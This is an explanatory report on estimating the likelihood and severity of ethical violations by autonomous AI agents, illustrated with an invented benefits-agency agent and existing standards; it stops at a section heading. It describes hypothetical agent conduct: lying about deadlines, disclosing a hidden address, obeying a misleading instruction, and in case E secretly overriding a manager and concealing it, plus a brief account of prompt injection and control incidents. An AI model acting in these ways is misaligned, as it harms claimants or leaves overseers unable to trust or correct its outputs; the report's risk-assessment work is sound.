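# Estimating the likelihood and severity of ethical violations by autonomous AI systems

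## What a risk assessment does, and what autonomy changes

A risk assessment is a structured judgement about what could go wrong with an activity, how likely that is and how bad it would be. People use one to decide whether to go ahead, and with what safeguards. Engineers, regulators and insurers have long assessed reactors, machinery, medicines and consumer goods in this way. Organisations now assess AI agents too. These are programs that use an AI model to work through a task in many steps, with tools such as databases and e-mail, and without a person directing each step.

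An ethical violation is an action by an AI system that wrongs someone, or that causes harm the people responsible for the system had a duty to prevent. An autonomous agent can, for example, lie to people, expose their secrets or withhold what they are owed. The methods for estimating the likelihood and severity of violations come from fields where assessors can often count the past failures of well-understood parts. An agent's behaviour is harder to predict, and there are no records of many of its possible failures.

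Take an invented case. A public agency hands its benefit claims to an AI agent, which handles 200,000 cases a year. The agent reads claimants' files, writes to claimants and can suspend payments. No caseworker approves a letter or a suspension before it takes effect, though staff can read the log afterwards and switch the agent off. Every figure about this agency is invented, here and wherever it returns. Three possible violations concern the assessor:

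- Violation A: the agent gives a claimant a false deadline in order to close a case.
- Violation B: the agent discloses a claimant's address to her abusive former partner.
- Violation C: the agent suspends an entitled claimant's payment for a month.

The false deadline may not harm the claimant if she ignores it. The disclosed address could get her killed. The suspended payment costs her a known sum, but the consequences of missing a month's rent are harder to estimate.

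### Three definitions of risk

The broadest definition comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. Its *Risk management* (2018), the guidelines numbered ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives belong to the organisation managing the risk. If the agency's objective is to close cases quickly, the false deadline in violation A helps it when it closes a case, and an assessor who applied the definition literally could record the lie as an opportunity. The standard allows objectives of any kind and counts anyone a decision can affect as a stakeholder, so the agency could make honest treatment of claimants an objective. But someone at the agency has to write that objective down before the lie counts as a risk.

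The European Union's AI Act instead defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm (European Commission, *Article 3*). ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, usually cited as Guide 51, has almost the same wording. This definition leaves out the organisation's own goals, which benefits claimants. Neither text specifies how to calculate the combination, so two assessors with the same estimates can combine them differently. The assessment also depends heavily on what counts as harm. Guide 51 limits harm to people's health, property and the environment, so it may not cover the false deadline at all, even though the deadline wrongs the claimant whether or not she loses anything by it. Article 3 of the Act does not define harm, but its list of "serious incidents" includes breaches of EU-law duties that protect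 fundamental rights.

The narrowest definition of risk is expected loss, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), this is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines, and some analysts accept no other. *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter on the vocabulary of safety engineering, credits the definition to the mathematician Abraham De Moivre, in a Royal Society paper of 1711. The encyclopedia entry traces its use within risk analysis to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the danger from nuclear accidents.

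Expected loss works well for violation C. Suppose the agent wrongly suspends one case in 2,000. That makes 100 claimants a year, each losing a month's payment, and at £800 a month the expected loss is £80,000. The agency can compare that figure with the price of a safeguard. Expected loss is harder to apply to violation B, because there is no agreed price for a woman's hidden address. The chapter's definition allows risk to be a list with one entry for each kind of harm, and the entries don't need a common unit. The agency would then report 100 lost months of payment, along with the number of disclosed addresses and the number of false deadlines. That would be an honest report, but the agency couldn't use it to see which item to fix first.

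Averages can also mislead where rare and extreme events dominate, according to the same chapter. A disclosed address might lead to nothing worse than a hurried move in most years and to a death in one year, so the average harm over those years would not match the harm in any of them.

For an agent that deals with the public, the AI Act's definition is probably the best starting point of the three, provided the assessor counts wrongs as well as harms. It begins with the people affected and does not require putting a price on everything. Expected loss is still useful within a single kind of harm, where people agree on the unit.

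### From hazard to harm

ISO/IEC Guide 51 divides the route to harm into stages. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is one in which people are exposed to the hazard, and a hazardous event is one that can cause the harm. In violation B, the hazard is an agent that holds confidential addresses and can write letters. The hazardous situation arises when a claimant has fled a partner who is still in contact with the agency about an old joint claim. The hazardous event is the letter that contains her new address. The harm occurs when he arrives at her door, or when she has to move again.

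In the guide, the probability of harm depends on exposure to the hazard, whether the event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. The agency therefore has to find out how many of its 200,000 files hold an address that somebody must not see, how often the agent releases one, and whether anyone would notice in time to warn the person at risk. Tests of the agent mainly help answer the second question, and the agency has to answer the other two from its own records and procedures.

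The *Risk Lexicon*, a glossary from Britain's product-safety regulator, OPSS, notes that some regulatory settings use the likelihood of non-compliance in place of the likelihood of harm. This is reasonable for violation B, since each disclosure is already a wrong and the agency can count disclosures far more easily than it can trace what a former partner did next.

ISO 31000 uses "consequence" where Guide 51 uses "severity", and the two words serve the same purpose in most assessments. ISO 31000 also uses "likelihood" instead of "probability", because English speakers tend to read "probability" as a mathematical term. Assessors can express likelihood as a number, a band or a phrase such as "about once a year".

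### The steps

Most standards describe the same cycle: identify the risks, estimate them, evaluate them, treat the ones that are too large, and review. Under ISO 31000, the organisation first sets the scope of the assessment and the criteria for judging its results. Setting the criteria first matters because an agency that has already seen its estimates can easily set the limit just above them.

Identification in Guide 51 starts with the assessor listing the likely users, including vulnerable ones, and anyone else the product affects. The assessor then considers the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The guide's markers of vulnerability include age, literacy and physical or mental condition, which would apply to many benefit claimants. The AI Act extends foreseeable misuse to interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. For the agency, that could mean claimants'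 own AI assistants writing in on their behalf.

Estimation, which ISO calls risk analysis, attaches a likelihood and a severity to each item on the list. Evaluation then compares the result with the criteria. AI developers use "evaluation" differently, to mean running a system on test tasks and scoring what it does. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) distinguish this kind of testing from risk assessment. Risk assessment sets out in advance the possible harms, their severity and likelihood, and what the organisation will accept. Testing checks whether the failures occur, how often and under what conditions. They argue that a risk assessment stays "declarative and symbolic" without testing, and that test results need a risk assessment to supply the standard they are measured against. An agency that buys an agent on the strength of its test scores has done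 some of the testing but no risk assessment.

Treatment means changing something to reduce the risk, after which the assessor estimates it again. Review continues once the system is in use because earlier tests can miss problems, as they did with car airbags. Before airbags became common, around 1990, engineers had tested them in simulated crashes using dummies of many body weights, including ones representing infants and pregnant women. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, inflating airbags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly lightly, and engineers reduced these injuries only by studying real accidents.

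Several general standards apply this cycle to AI. They call for estimates of likelihood and severity but set no limits on either. Version 1.0 of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute, asks organisations to document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact they identify, good or bad, and to set priorities accordingly. It also calls for documented test sets and metrics, but El Filali and Bedar observe that it avoids prescribing how much testing is enough. ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, applies the ISO 31000 process to AI and separates consequences for the business from consequences for individuals and for society. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, gives guidance on assessing an AI system's foreseeable effects on individuals, groups and societies. A third edition of ISO 31000 is in committee draft, and ISO's stage date for the close of comments is 1 March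 2026.

### Risk before and after safeguards

Assessors often estimate the same risk twice. Inherent risk is the risk without safeguards, and residual risk is what remains once they are working. Suppose, as before, that the agent would wrongly suspend 100 claimants a year, and that the agency now has a caseworker review each suspension before it takes effect. If she catches 80, the inherent risk is 100 wrongful suspensions a year and the residual risk is 20. Keeping both figures shows how much the agency depends on one caseworker, and what to expect if her workload doubles.

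Inherent risk is harder to determine for an AI agent than for a machine. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and assessors can disagree about whether that training is a safeguard, which an estimate of inherent risk should leave out, or part of the agent itself. Either answer is acceptable if the assessor records it. Otherwise, nobody can compare the inherent risk of two agents.

Guide 51 ranks safeguards in a fixed order, with designing out the hazard first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Taking away the agent's power to suspend payments would design out violation C. The caseworker's review is a guard, and a line in each letter telling claimants how to check a deadline is information. The guide uses this order because even good guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. A safeguard can also create a new risk. If suspensions wait for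 review, restorations of payment may end up in the same queue, and the delay would leave claimants without money.

Adding safeguards reduces risk less than it seems to when they share a weakness. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Multiplying the three chances gives a one in a billion chance that all of them fail, but a single fire could destroy all three. Two AI checkers that run on the same underlying model may also fail together.

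### Ranks and measured quantities

An agency that has not yet deployed its agent will rarely have counts like these. It usually falls back on an ordinal scale, a ranking such as 1 to 5 in which the gaps between ranks have no fixed size. Ordinal scales are accepted in safety work, and *Definitions and Terminology* cites aviation certification as a field that uses them. Most risk matrices, the grids that assign a risk level to each pair of likelihood and severity categories, also use them.

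When likelihood and severity ranks are multiplied, the order of the resulting scores can depend on how the ranks are numbered. Suppose a panel gives the false deadline a 5 for likelihood and a 2 for severity, and gives the disclosed address a 1 and a 5. The scores are 10 and 5, so the false deadline looks twice as serious. But the panel decided only that each severity rank is worse than the one below it. Numbering the same five ranks 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 preserves that decision, yet the false deadline still scores 10 while the disclosed address now scores 16, which reverses their order even though nothing about the agent has changed.

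Measured quantities do not have this problem, since a hundred wrongful suspensions is twice as many as fifty, whatever labels are used. Ranks are still enough to compare two violations when one ranks higher on both likelihood and severity, because that one is the larger risk however the ranks are numbered. But ranks alone are not enough to compare a frequent lie with a rarer, more severe disclosure.

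### What autonomy changes

Researchers have not agreed on what makes a system an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the field along five dimensions, including autonomy, the capacity to operate without external guidance. The AI Act's definition of an AI system refers to "varying levels of autonomy", but Article 3 does not list the levels.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the human user. From lowest to highest autonomy, the user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help; a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work; a consultant, whom the agent asks for advice while it leads; an approver, who only consents to particular actions; and an observer, who watches and can stop the agent. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the system's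 capability. This suits an assessor better than a definition based on capability, because an organisation can change the level without changing the model. The benefits agent, as first described, runs at the observer level. Adding the caseworker's review moves suspensions to the approver level and leaves letters at the observer level.

A higher level of autonomy means more steps between human checks. El Filali and Bedar point out that agents produce trajectories of decisions, tool calls and changes of state, so an agent that succeeds once and fails intermittently may be unacceptable even with a strong average score. Small error rates also add up over many steps. If a case takes 20 steps and the agent has an independent 99.9% chance of getting each one right, it will finish about 98% of cases without an error. The other 2% is roughly 4,000 cases a year. Real errors cluster and many would be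 harmless, so this is only a rough guide to scale. A caseworker who read the file at each step would have 20 chances to catch a mistake, while an observer may have none.

Autonomy also tends to come with wider permissions, and these determine which hazards exist. A program that only drafts letters cannot suspend a payment. Some hazards require a combination of permissions. Violation B, the disclosure of an address, is possible only if the agent can both see the address and write to someone, and each of these permissions looks routine in a list of software requirements. An assessor should therefore begin with everything the agent can do, including what nobody intends it to do.

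An autonomous system can also harm people who don't use it. Someone who asks a chatbot a question reads the reply and may spot the mistake. The benefits agent's users are the agency's staff, but its letters go to claimants, and in violation B the danger comes from a former partner who may have no claim at all. Complaints from users will not reveal harms to other people. The agency also cannot assume that its staff will step in at the right moment. Lassiter and Bent cite work by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when a human needed to take over from an agent. To count a watching caseworker as a safeguard against violation B, the agency needs evidence that she would see the letter before the former partner does.

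## What counts as an ethical violation by a machine

The benefits agency cannot estimate how often its agent commits ethical violations until it decides which actions count. One published definition is based on harm, another on values, and another on the responsibilities people have to each other. The newest, from October 2026, covers significant actions that breach an operator's limits, even if they hurt nobody. The same year of letters could therefore contain thousands of violations under one definition and none under another.

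### Harm to well-being and risk to values

BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, is almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in robotics, according to Winfield and Winkle's *RoboTed* (2020). It treats anything likely to damage psychological, societal or environmental well-being as an ethical harm. The guide lists 20 hazards and their risks in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal group includes deception, loss of trust and breaches of confidentiality.

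The definition and the list come from the first edition of BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016). BSI, the British standards body, withdrew that edition on 27 March 2023 and published the current one, *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), on the same day. BSI's summary of the revision (2023) mentions updates to one table and two clauses, editorial corrections and renumbering, but no new definitions. Even so, a contract or policy that quotes a definition should use the 2023 wording.

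The definition of ethical harm is broad. Drawing on BS 8611, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024) point out in *EHAZOP* that a user's perception of bias can be an ethical harm even if no bias occurs. On that reading, the agency would record the distress of claimants who wrongly believe that the agent discriminates against them. The agency should want to know about that distress, but it would be a mistake to classify it as discrimination. But the definition leaves out financial loss, so a missed month's payment counts mainly for the worry it causes.

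The 2016 edition has two further limits for an agency that uses software. Its foreword left "non-embodied autonomous systems", such as the benefits agent, unaddressed, according to *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017). The document is also guidance, not a specification, so nobody can claim to comply with it. The agency can use its list of hazards, but not as a basis for certification.

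The 2016 edition defines ethical risk as the probability that ethical harm will result from the "frequency and severity of exposure to a hazard". Taken literally, this makes severity a property of the exposure, such as how long a child plays with a robot, and not of the resulting harm. An assessor who followed the wording closely would have nowhere to record that one harm is worse than another.

*Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) quotes the definitions in IEEE 7000, an engineering standard for handling ethical concerns during system design. The standard defines an ethical risk as a risk to ethical values, and an ethical value as one that, within human culture, "supports a judgment on what is right or wrong". It uses "risk" in the same sense as ISO 31000. The process also has an international edition, and the British version, BSI's *Systems and software engineering* (2023),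 is current.

A definition based on values can cover the false deadline in violation A without looking for a victim's losses, since the lie is a breach of honesty. But somebody has to choose the values. If the agency listed efficiency and respect but forgot honesty, the lie would count only if someone argued that it was disrespectful. ISO 31000 has the same difficulty with objectives. Douglas and colleagues raise a similar worry about Blackman's business method, which treats ethical risks as threats to an organisation's own values. Those values may conflict with the values of the surrounding society, especially if the organisation doesn't care about its reputation.

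### Why harm alone is too narrow

A harm is a setback to someone's interests, and a wrong is a breach of a duty owed to someone. Douglas and colleagues argue that BS 8611, by concentrating on harm, gives too little weight to wrongs. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An assessment of ethical risk should count every way in which a system may breach duties to people.
2. Some actions breach duties to people without setting back anyone's interests. Someone who drives recklessly and hits nobody may have done wrong, though not necessarily any harm.
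3. A definition based on harm counts only setbacks to interests.
4. A definition based on harm therefore leaves out some of what the assessment should count.

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise, which the driving example supports less than it seems to. A risk assessment made in advance counts probable harm as well as actual harm, so an assessor who rode with the driver every night would expect a collision eventually and could flag the driving under a definition based on harm. BS 8611 itself covers anything "likely" to compromise well-being. The example is stronger in retrospect, when a register of harms shows nothing for a year of reckless driving.

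A clearer case would involve almost no danger. Suppose the benefits agent unnecessarily opens a claimant's medical file, uses nothing in it, and leaves no trace that anyone reads. The claimant suffers no loss and never finds out. Many people would still say that the agency has wronged her, because it had no legitimate reason to look.

One reply is to count breaches of rights as harms. Ignoring people's rights may distress them, or lead to discrimination and disrespect that damage society, and BS 8611 covers psychological and societal well-being. If animals and nature have rights, the same reasoning applies to environmental harm. This approach would also be practical, because the agency could keep one register and use existing safety engineering methods.

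Douglas and colleagues are not persuaded. They cite Blackman's warning that equating harms with wrongs hides the cases where an act is one but not the other. They add that calling the imposition of a risk a harm does not adequately explain why imposing it is wrong when the risk never materializes. In the medical file example, if the claimant never learns that the agent opened her file, she feels no distress, and one unnoticed look is unlikely to change how society treats her. The assessor can call the act a harm only by stretching "harm" to mean the same as "wrong". The agency then has a single register, but can no longer use it to distinguish lies that have no effect on claimants from lies that make them lose their homes.

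Harm can also occur without a wrong. If the agent correctly stops a payment to someone who isn't entitled to it, she loses money, but the agency has not wronged her. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which sets out a structure for arguing that a system is ethically acceptable, deals with this by limiting its goal to "unjustified harm". It gives the example of driving to the shops, which puts other people at some risk but is permissible if the driver is careful. Even if neither hits anyone, a reckless driver differs from a careful one because he took a risk with other people's safety that he could not justify.

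The argument succeeds, but it does not show that harm-based assessment is useless. An assessor who counts probable harm will catch most dangerous conduct, but she will miss wrongs that carry little danger, such as lies that nobody believes and confidential information accessed without consequence.

### Whose violation it is

Douglas and colleagues define an ethical risk for AI as any risk associated with a system that may lead stakeholders to fail in their ethical responsibilities to other stakeholders. Stakeholders are people or groups who affect the system or are affected by it, so claimants qualify even though they never use the agent. Stakeholders' responsibilities to each other depend partly on their roles. The agency, for example, owes claimants truthful letters and correct payments because of its role.

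This definition also settles whose violation it is, at least if machines are not moral agents. Moral agency is the capacity to reason about ethics and act on that reasoning. People still dispute whether an AI system could have it, and Douglas and colleagues assume that only human persons do. They compare causes that lack it to a storm, which can damage a house without being ethically responsible for the damage. On this assumption, when the AI agent discloses the address in violation B, it performs the action, but the agency breaches its duty to the claimant. "A violation by a machine" is then shorthand for a machine's action that breaches someone else's duty.

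Under this definition, a claimant can be at ethical risk before the agent makes its first mistake. Any risk involves people who decide whether to run it, people who benefit, and people who are exposed to it. At the agency, managers decide, the agency saves staff time, and claimants are exposed. Claimants cannot choose a different agency, and nobody consulted them about the agent. Douglas and colleagues hold that people who depend on others' decisions in this way are already at ethical risk, because the decision-makers could come to dominate them. BS 8611's definition would not cover the claimants' situation before a mistake occurs unless the arrangement itself was likely to damage well-being.

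Assigning responsibility is harder in practice, because AI systems can create "responsibility gaps", situations in which it seems right to hold someone responsible but there is real doubt about whom. Blame normally requires that a moral agent caused the event, acted freely and knew the likely effects, and that the act was wrong. In violation B, different parties meet different conditions. The AI agent caused the disclosure but isn't a moral agent. The manager who approved the purchase is a moral agent but did not know that the AI agent would write that letter. The developers trained the model but could not predict its output either.

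Douglas and colleagues distinguish four kinds of gap:

- A culpability gap exists when nobody can fairly take the blame for what the system did.
- A moral accountability gap exists when someone who relied on the system cannot explain its output to another person.
- A public accountability gap is the same failure by an official, who owes the explanation to the people affected by a decision.
- An active responsibility gap exists when developers or users are unaware of their obligations, or lack the means or the motivation to meet them.

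None of these gaps removes every responsibility. Developers still control how they reduce a system's risks and whether they follow the rules, and they can owe people an explanation even when they are not to blame. The agency can record the disclosure as a violation, warn the claimant and find her a safe address before settling who was at fault.

But the gaps do expose a weakness in defining ethical risk as failed responsibility. Suppose the agency tested the agent thoroughly, limited its access to addresses and checked its letters, and one disclosure still got through. The disclosure counts as a violation if the agency's responsibility was to keep the address secret, but not if it was to take reasonable care. An assessor therefore can't apply the definition until somebody has written the duty down. For the woman in hiding, the duty that matters is clearly to keep the address secret, so an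 assessor should write it that way and treat blame as a separate question.

### Actions beyond an operator's limits

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* approaches the matter from the operator's perspective. The three US agencies published it on 16 October 2026, according to The National Law Review. It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and the agencies say these may also suit organisations that deploy them. It uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because of a recent executive order on official terminology, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

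The document defines a "control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise a policy, control or security measure through which the operator defines the task or keeps human oversight. The operator's limits may be explicit or implicit, and the actions need not affect anyone outside the organisation. A control "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the benefits agent tried to e-mail a claimant's landlord without being asked and a filter blocked the message, the agency would log a near-miss.

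A cybersecurity incident targets an information system, whereas a control incident originates from an AI system. An incident can be both, as when an agent breaks into someone else's computers. A control incident need not involve hacking, and the document's examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised contact with outsiders.

An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. Actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that an agent reads as an order, therefore count as instructed. The definition separates these cases because an agent that departs from its instructions on its own needs a different remedy from one that an outsider has tricked. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company calls this a blind spot, and he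 has a point as far as victims are concerned. If a former partner got the address in violation B by planting such text in his own letter to the agency, the claimant would be in the same danger.

NIST's slides on AI incident response also propose a category based on harm, "AI-induced incidents", in which harm results from the use or failure of an AI system other than through a breach of its security. NIST is considering separate guidance on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions that may cause harm, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The control definition was therefore not meant to cover everything an agent might do to people, and an agency that used it as its only test would be misusing it.

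### Five cases

Two more invented cases are a harder test of the definitions than violations A to C. In case D, a manager who is behind on her targets instructs the agent to send refused claimants letters saying they cannot appeal, although the law gives them a month to do so. The agent sends the letters. In case E, the agent receives the same instruction but puts the correct appeal rights in the letters and tells nobody about the change.

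| Case | BS 8611 (2016 wording) | IEEE 7000 | Douglas and colleagues | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: false deadline | Yes, if likely to cause distress or loss of trust | Yes, if honesty is a listed value | Yes | Only if significant and against a stated or implied rule |
| B: disclosed address | Yes | Yes, if privacy or safety is listed | Yes, if the duty is to keep the address secret | Yes, unless an outsider planted the instruction |
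| C: wrongful suspension | Yes, through distress | Yes, if fairness is listed | Yes, if the duty is to pay correctly | Probably not |
| D: agent obeys and misleads | Yes, if likely to cause distress or loss of trust | Yes, if honesty is listed | Yes | No |
| E: agent disobeys and tells the truth | No | Depends on whether human control is listed | Not towards claimants | Yes, if significant |

Violation C illustrates the difference between an error and a loss of control. The agency gave the agent the power to suspend payments, so the agent can use that power badly without exceeding its limits. A hundred wrongful suspensions a year could therefore involve no control incidents.

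Case D is the strongest reason not to rely on the control definition alone. The agent did as it was told, so there is no control incident, however many people lose their appeals. An agency that counted only control incidents could have its agent mislead every refused claimant and still report no violations for the year. Under the definition offered by Douglas and colleagues, Case D is clearly a violation, because the manager failed in her responsibility to the claimants and used the agent to do it.

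Case E is harder to classify. It is not an ethical violation, because nobody was wronged and claimants kept a right that the manager had tried to hide from them. It is probably still a control incident, because the agent overrode an instruction and concealed this, so the agency can no longer vouch for its letters. Next time the agent may override a sound instruction, such as one to withhold an address. Under the definition based on responsibilities, the concealment also matters to staff, who cannot meet their own duties to claimants if they don't know what the agent is sending out.

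How the agent disobeys matters. If it had declined to write the false sentence and reported its refusal to a caseworker, the claimants would not have received the lie, and staff would have known what had happened. Calling that a compromise of human oversight would be odd, even if the manager was annoyed.

The agency should therefore ask separately, for every event, whether the action wronged anyone or caused harm that somebody had a duty to prevent, and whether the agent exceeded its limits. The answer to both is usually yes for the disclosed address. The lie in case D is a wrong within the agent's limits, and the remedy is to withdraw the instruction and deal with the manager. Case E also requires dealing with the manager, along with better controls on the agent. If the agency combined wrongs and breaches of limits in a single count of "incidents", it could not tell from the count which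 remedy was needed.

### Finding and rating violations in practice

A definition is useful only if assessors can find the events it covers. The list of hazards in BS 8611 helps but is incomplete. Menon and colleagues adapted a method from safety engineering in which a group examines each of a system's functions using guide words such as "more", "early", "opposite" and "never". For each word, the group considers what would follow if the function differed in that way from the user's expectations. They tried the method on Ari, a humanoid robot whose functions included offering a video call to a user who seems lonely. One hazard they found, which BS 8611 does not list, was that Ari might wrongly conclude that a user is lonely, and the user might start to doubt her own feelings.

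The participants were the paper's five authors, so the trial shows that the method can produce new ideas but not that outsiders would get the same results. *X-HAZOP* (2025) has since reported on several workshops with related techniques. The guide words are easy to apply to the benefits agent. For "never", the group might consider a claimant who never receives the letter she expects confirming her claim. She may conclude that the claim has lapsed and stop pursuing it.

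*Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot* (McGinn, Scott and colleagues, 2023) used two methods to look for problems with a robot due to enter the radiology department of a European hospital. The first, an open-ended critical thinking exercise called the ethics canvas, identified 49 ways in which the robot was likely to affect key stakeholders and 11 ways in which its failure or misuse was likely to affect the service. These findings led to eight safeguards. The risk assessment method in BS 8611 then identified nine risks with a high likelihood of occurring, which led to eight more safeguards. The additional safeguards suggest that the canvas alone would have left gaps, and McGinn and colleagues describe the two tools as complementary.

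The 49 and the 9 measure different things. An effect on a stakeholder need not be a harm, let alone a wrong. The nine risks stand out for their likelihood, and their number doesn't show how serious they are.

Winfield and Winkle used one rating for both likelihood and severity when they assessed RoboTed, a hypothetical robot teddy bear. They designed the bear to recognise its owner, tell stories, and let parents watch, listen and speak through it from elsewhere. They identified 13 hazards and rated four High, eight Medium and one Low. Their text describes the rating of the physical hazards as the likelihood that the risk occurs, but the notes to their tables call it the "risk level".

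The ratings seem to mix likelihood and severity. Tripping over the bear and an overheating battery are both rated Medium, although a battery fire is presumably rarer and could be far worse. The risk that parents come to rely on the child-minding function is rated High, and Winfield and Winkle recommend removing the function because the risk "and its consequences" are so great, which is a judgement about severity as well as likelihood. The lack of a data log, which would make accidents hard to investigate, is also rated High, but likelihood hardly applies to it because it is a feature of the design.

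The exercise was still useful because it led Winfield and Winkle to drop one function and propose a "needs to sleep" feature that would limit a child's playing time. They also found hazards that the 2016 edition of BS 8611 did not list, including weak security. They acknowledge that the process is subjective and that no agreed measures exist for psychological hazards such as excessive trust. They recommend involving a wide range of users and consulting psychologists or social scientists.

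*Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) applies the same single column to Purrble, a plush toy already on sale that calms down when a child cuddles it. The risk that it disturbs family relationships received all three ratings, "L/M/H", because it varied so much between families. The risk that families use it as a quick fix was rated low because the toy was new, but could rise as more people bought it. This rating reflects exposure, the number of occasions on which the harm could happen. The same column therefore holds likelihood in one row, severity in another and exposure in a third.

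The benefits agency can avoid this by recording exposure and severity in separate columns. If it doubled the number of cases its agent handles, exposure to violation B would roughly double, while the severity of a single disclosure would stay the same. With one combined rating, staff would see "High" before and after the change and could not tell that exposure had risen.

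## How severity is measured

The severity column in the agency's register needs a rule for what makes one outcome worse than another. Six dimensions cover most of what matters:

- Gravity is how badly the outcome sets back each person it affects.
- Number affected is how many people a single event reaches.
- Reversibility is how far anyone can restore those people to their earlier position, and with how much effort.
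- Duration is how long the effects last.
- Vulnerability is how much worse the same event is for these people than it would be for others.
- Concentration is how far the effects fall on one group.

These dimensions work better for harms than for wrongs. If the agent tells a lie that nobody acts on, there are no effects whose duration or reversibility can be assessed, so the assessor has to judge the lie's gravity by the breach itself. The false deadline in violation A is a worse lie than a false excuse for a late reply because it concerns a legal right.

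Duration and reversibility are easy to confuse. The wrongful suspension in violation C lasts a month, but the agency can repay the money. The letter in violation B takes only a second to send, but it discloses the claimant's address to her former partner, which can't be undone. The agency can help her move, which may restore her safety, but she would still lose her home.

If the register also has a column for likelihood, an assessor who enters the number of people affected under both likelihood and severity counts the same people twice. Suppose the agent wrongly suspends 100 claimants a year through 100 unrelated mistakes. Each event affects one person, so the 100 belongs under likelihood. If one faulty update makes the agent suspend all 100 on the same morning, that is a single event affecting 100 people, so the 100 belongs under severity. An agent can repeat the same mistake in every file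 it opens, whereas caseworkers' mistakes are mostly independent of each other.

An ordinary error rate can amount to discrimination when the errors are concentrated in one group. Suppose all 100 wrongly suspended claimants come from a group of 400 who write to the agency in a minority language. The error rate across the caseload is still 1 in 2,000, but within that group it is 1 in 4. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites a real case from the Netherlands, where a risk prediction system wrongly marked thousands of families as having defrauded the childcare benefits scheme. The paper counts the families' unequal treatment as a harm in addition to the money they lost.

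### The human rights criteria

The United Nations *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) use three criteria for severity: "scale, scope and irremediable character". These criteria are meant for companies, but a public agency, which has its own human rights duties as part of the state, can also use them.

Many organisations would fill in their risk registers differently if they followed the principles. Companies have to consider the risks to the people whose rights are at stake, and not only the risks to the company. An agency that rated violation B by the bad publicity it caused would give a low rating to any disclosure that newspapers missed. Small organisations can also have severe impacts, so a pilot with 50 claimants doesn't get a lower severity rating just because it is small.

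Under the principles, a company that cannot address every impact at once should start with those that are most severe or that a delay would make impossible to remedy. If the agency discovers a wrongful suspension and a disclosed address at the same time, it should first warn the woman whose address was disclosed, because she may still have time to leave.

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) develops these criteria for AI. It is non-binding guidance for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Severity consists of scale, scope and reversibility, and probability is a separate variable. Scale is how serious the expected consequence is. Scope covers the number of people affected and the time frame. Reversibility is how fully people can return to their earlier situation or an equivalent one.

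For each criterion the assessor works through a set of questions. Applied to violation C, with invented answers, they look like this:

| Criterion | What the assessor has to find out | The agency's answer for violation C |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Who could suffer the harm most seriously, and why | Claimants with no savings and rent due that week |
| Scope | What share of each group the harm reaches, how long it lasts, and whether it builds up over time or alongside other systems | 1 in 2,000 overall, 1 in 4 in one language group; rent arrears outlast the month |
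| Reversibility | How much effort it would take to restore people, and whether some need more than others | Repaying the money is easy; recovering a lost tenancy is not |

The Council of Europe uses "level of exposure" to mean the share of a group that a system harms, not the number of occasions on which a violation could happen. In its example, people of low socio-economic status may have a high level of exposure to the adverse impacts of a model that allocates public benefits.

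The questions are open-ended, without set levels. Only some of the illustrative examples include grades, which cover a system's reach and how long it may affect people. Reach is graded "small" for a chatbot that a charity with 60 employees uses to help survivors of domestic violence, "moderate" for a tool that filters about 10,000 job applicants a year, "large" for a health insurer's system covering 1.2 million people, and "very large" for an identity platform covering more than 50 million. The benefits agent, with 200,000 cases, would fall between moderate and large.

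These grades describe how many people a system deals with, not how badly a particular violation affects them, so an assessor should not copy them into the severity column. The charity's chatbot is the smallest of the four systems, but if it leaked a shelter's address, someone could be killed.

The Council of Europe's guidance does not grade scale or reversibility, and it lets the user combine the variables with a formula, a risk matrix or a set of rules. It does suggest considering both grave effects on a few people and slight effects on many. Two agencies could therefore follow the guidance faithfully and rate violation B differently. The lack of detail is understandable in a document meant for many legal systems, but the agency has to write its own levels.

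The guidance offers a starting point for measuring reversibility. It ranks the responses to an adverse impact from best to worst as avoiding it, reducing it, restoring the people affected, and compensating them. The agency could turn the last two into four levels. At the first level, it can restore the claimant fully, for example by repaying the money before her rent is due. At the second it can restore her only in part, at the third it can only compensate her, and at the fourth it can do neither because she is dead.

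Vulnerability can affect the ratings for all three criteria. Vulnerable people may suffer more from the same harm, a larger share of them may suffer it, and they may find recovery harder. If these are separate facts, each should count under its own criterion. But an assessor who raises all three ratings just because the claimants are poor, and then adds the ratings up, counts their poverty three times.

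### Where the top of the scale lies

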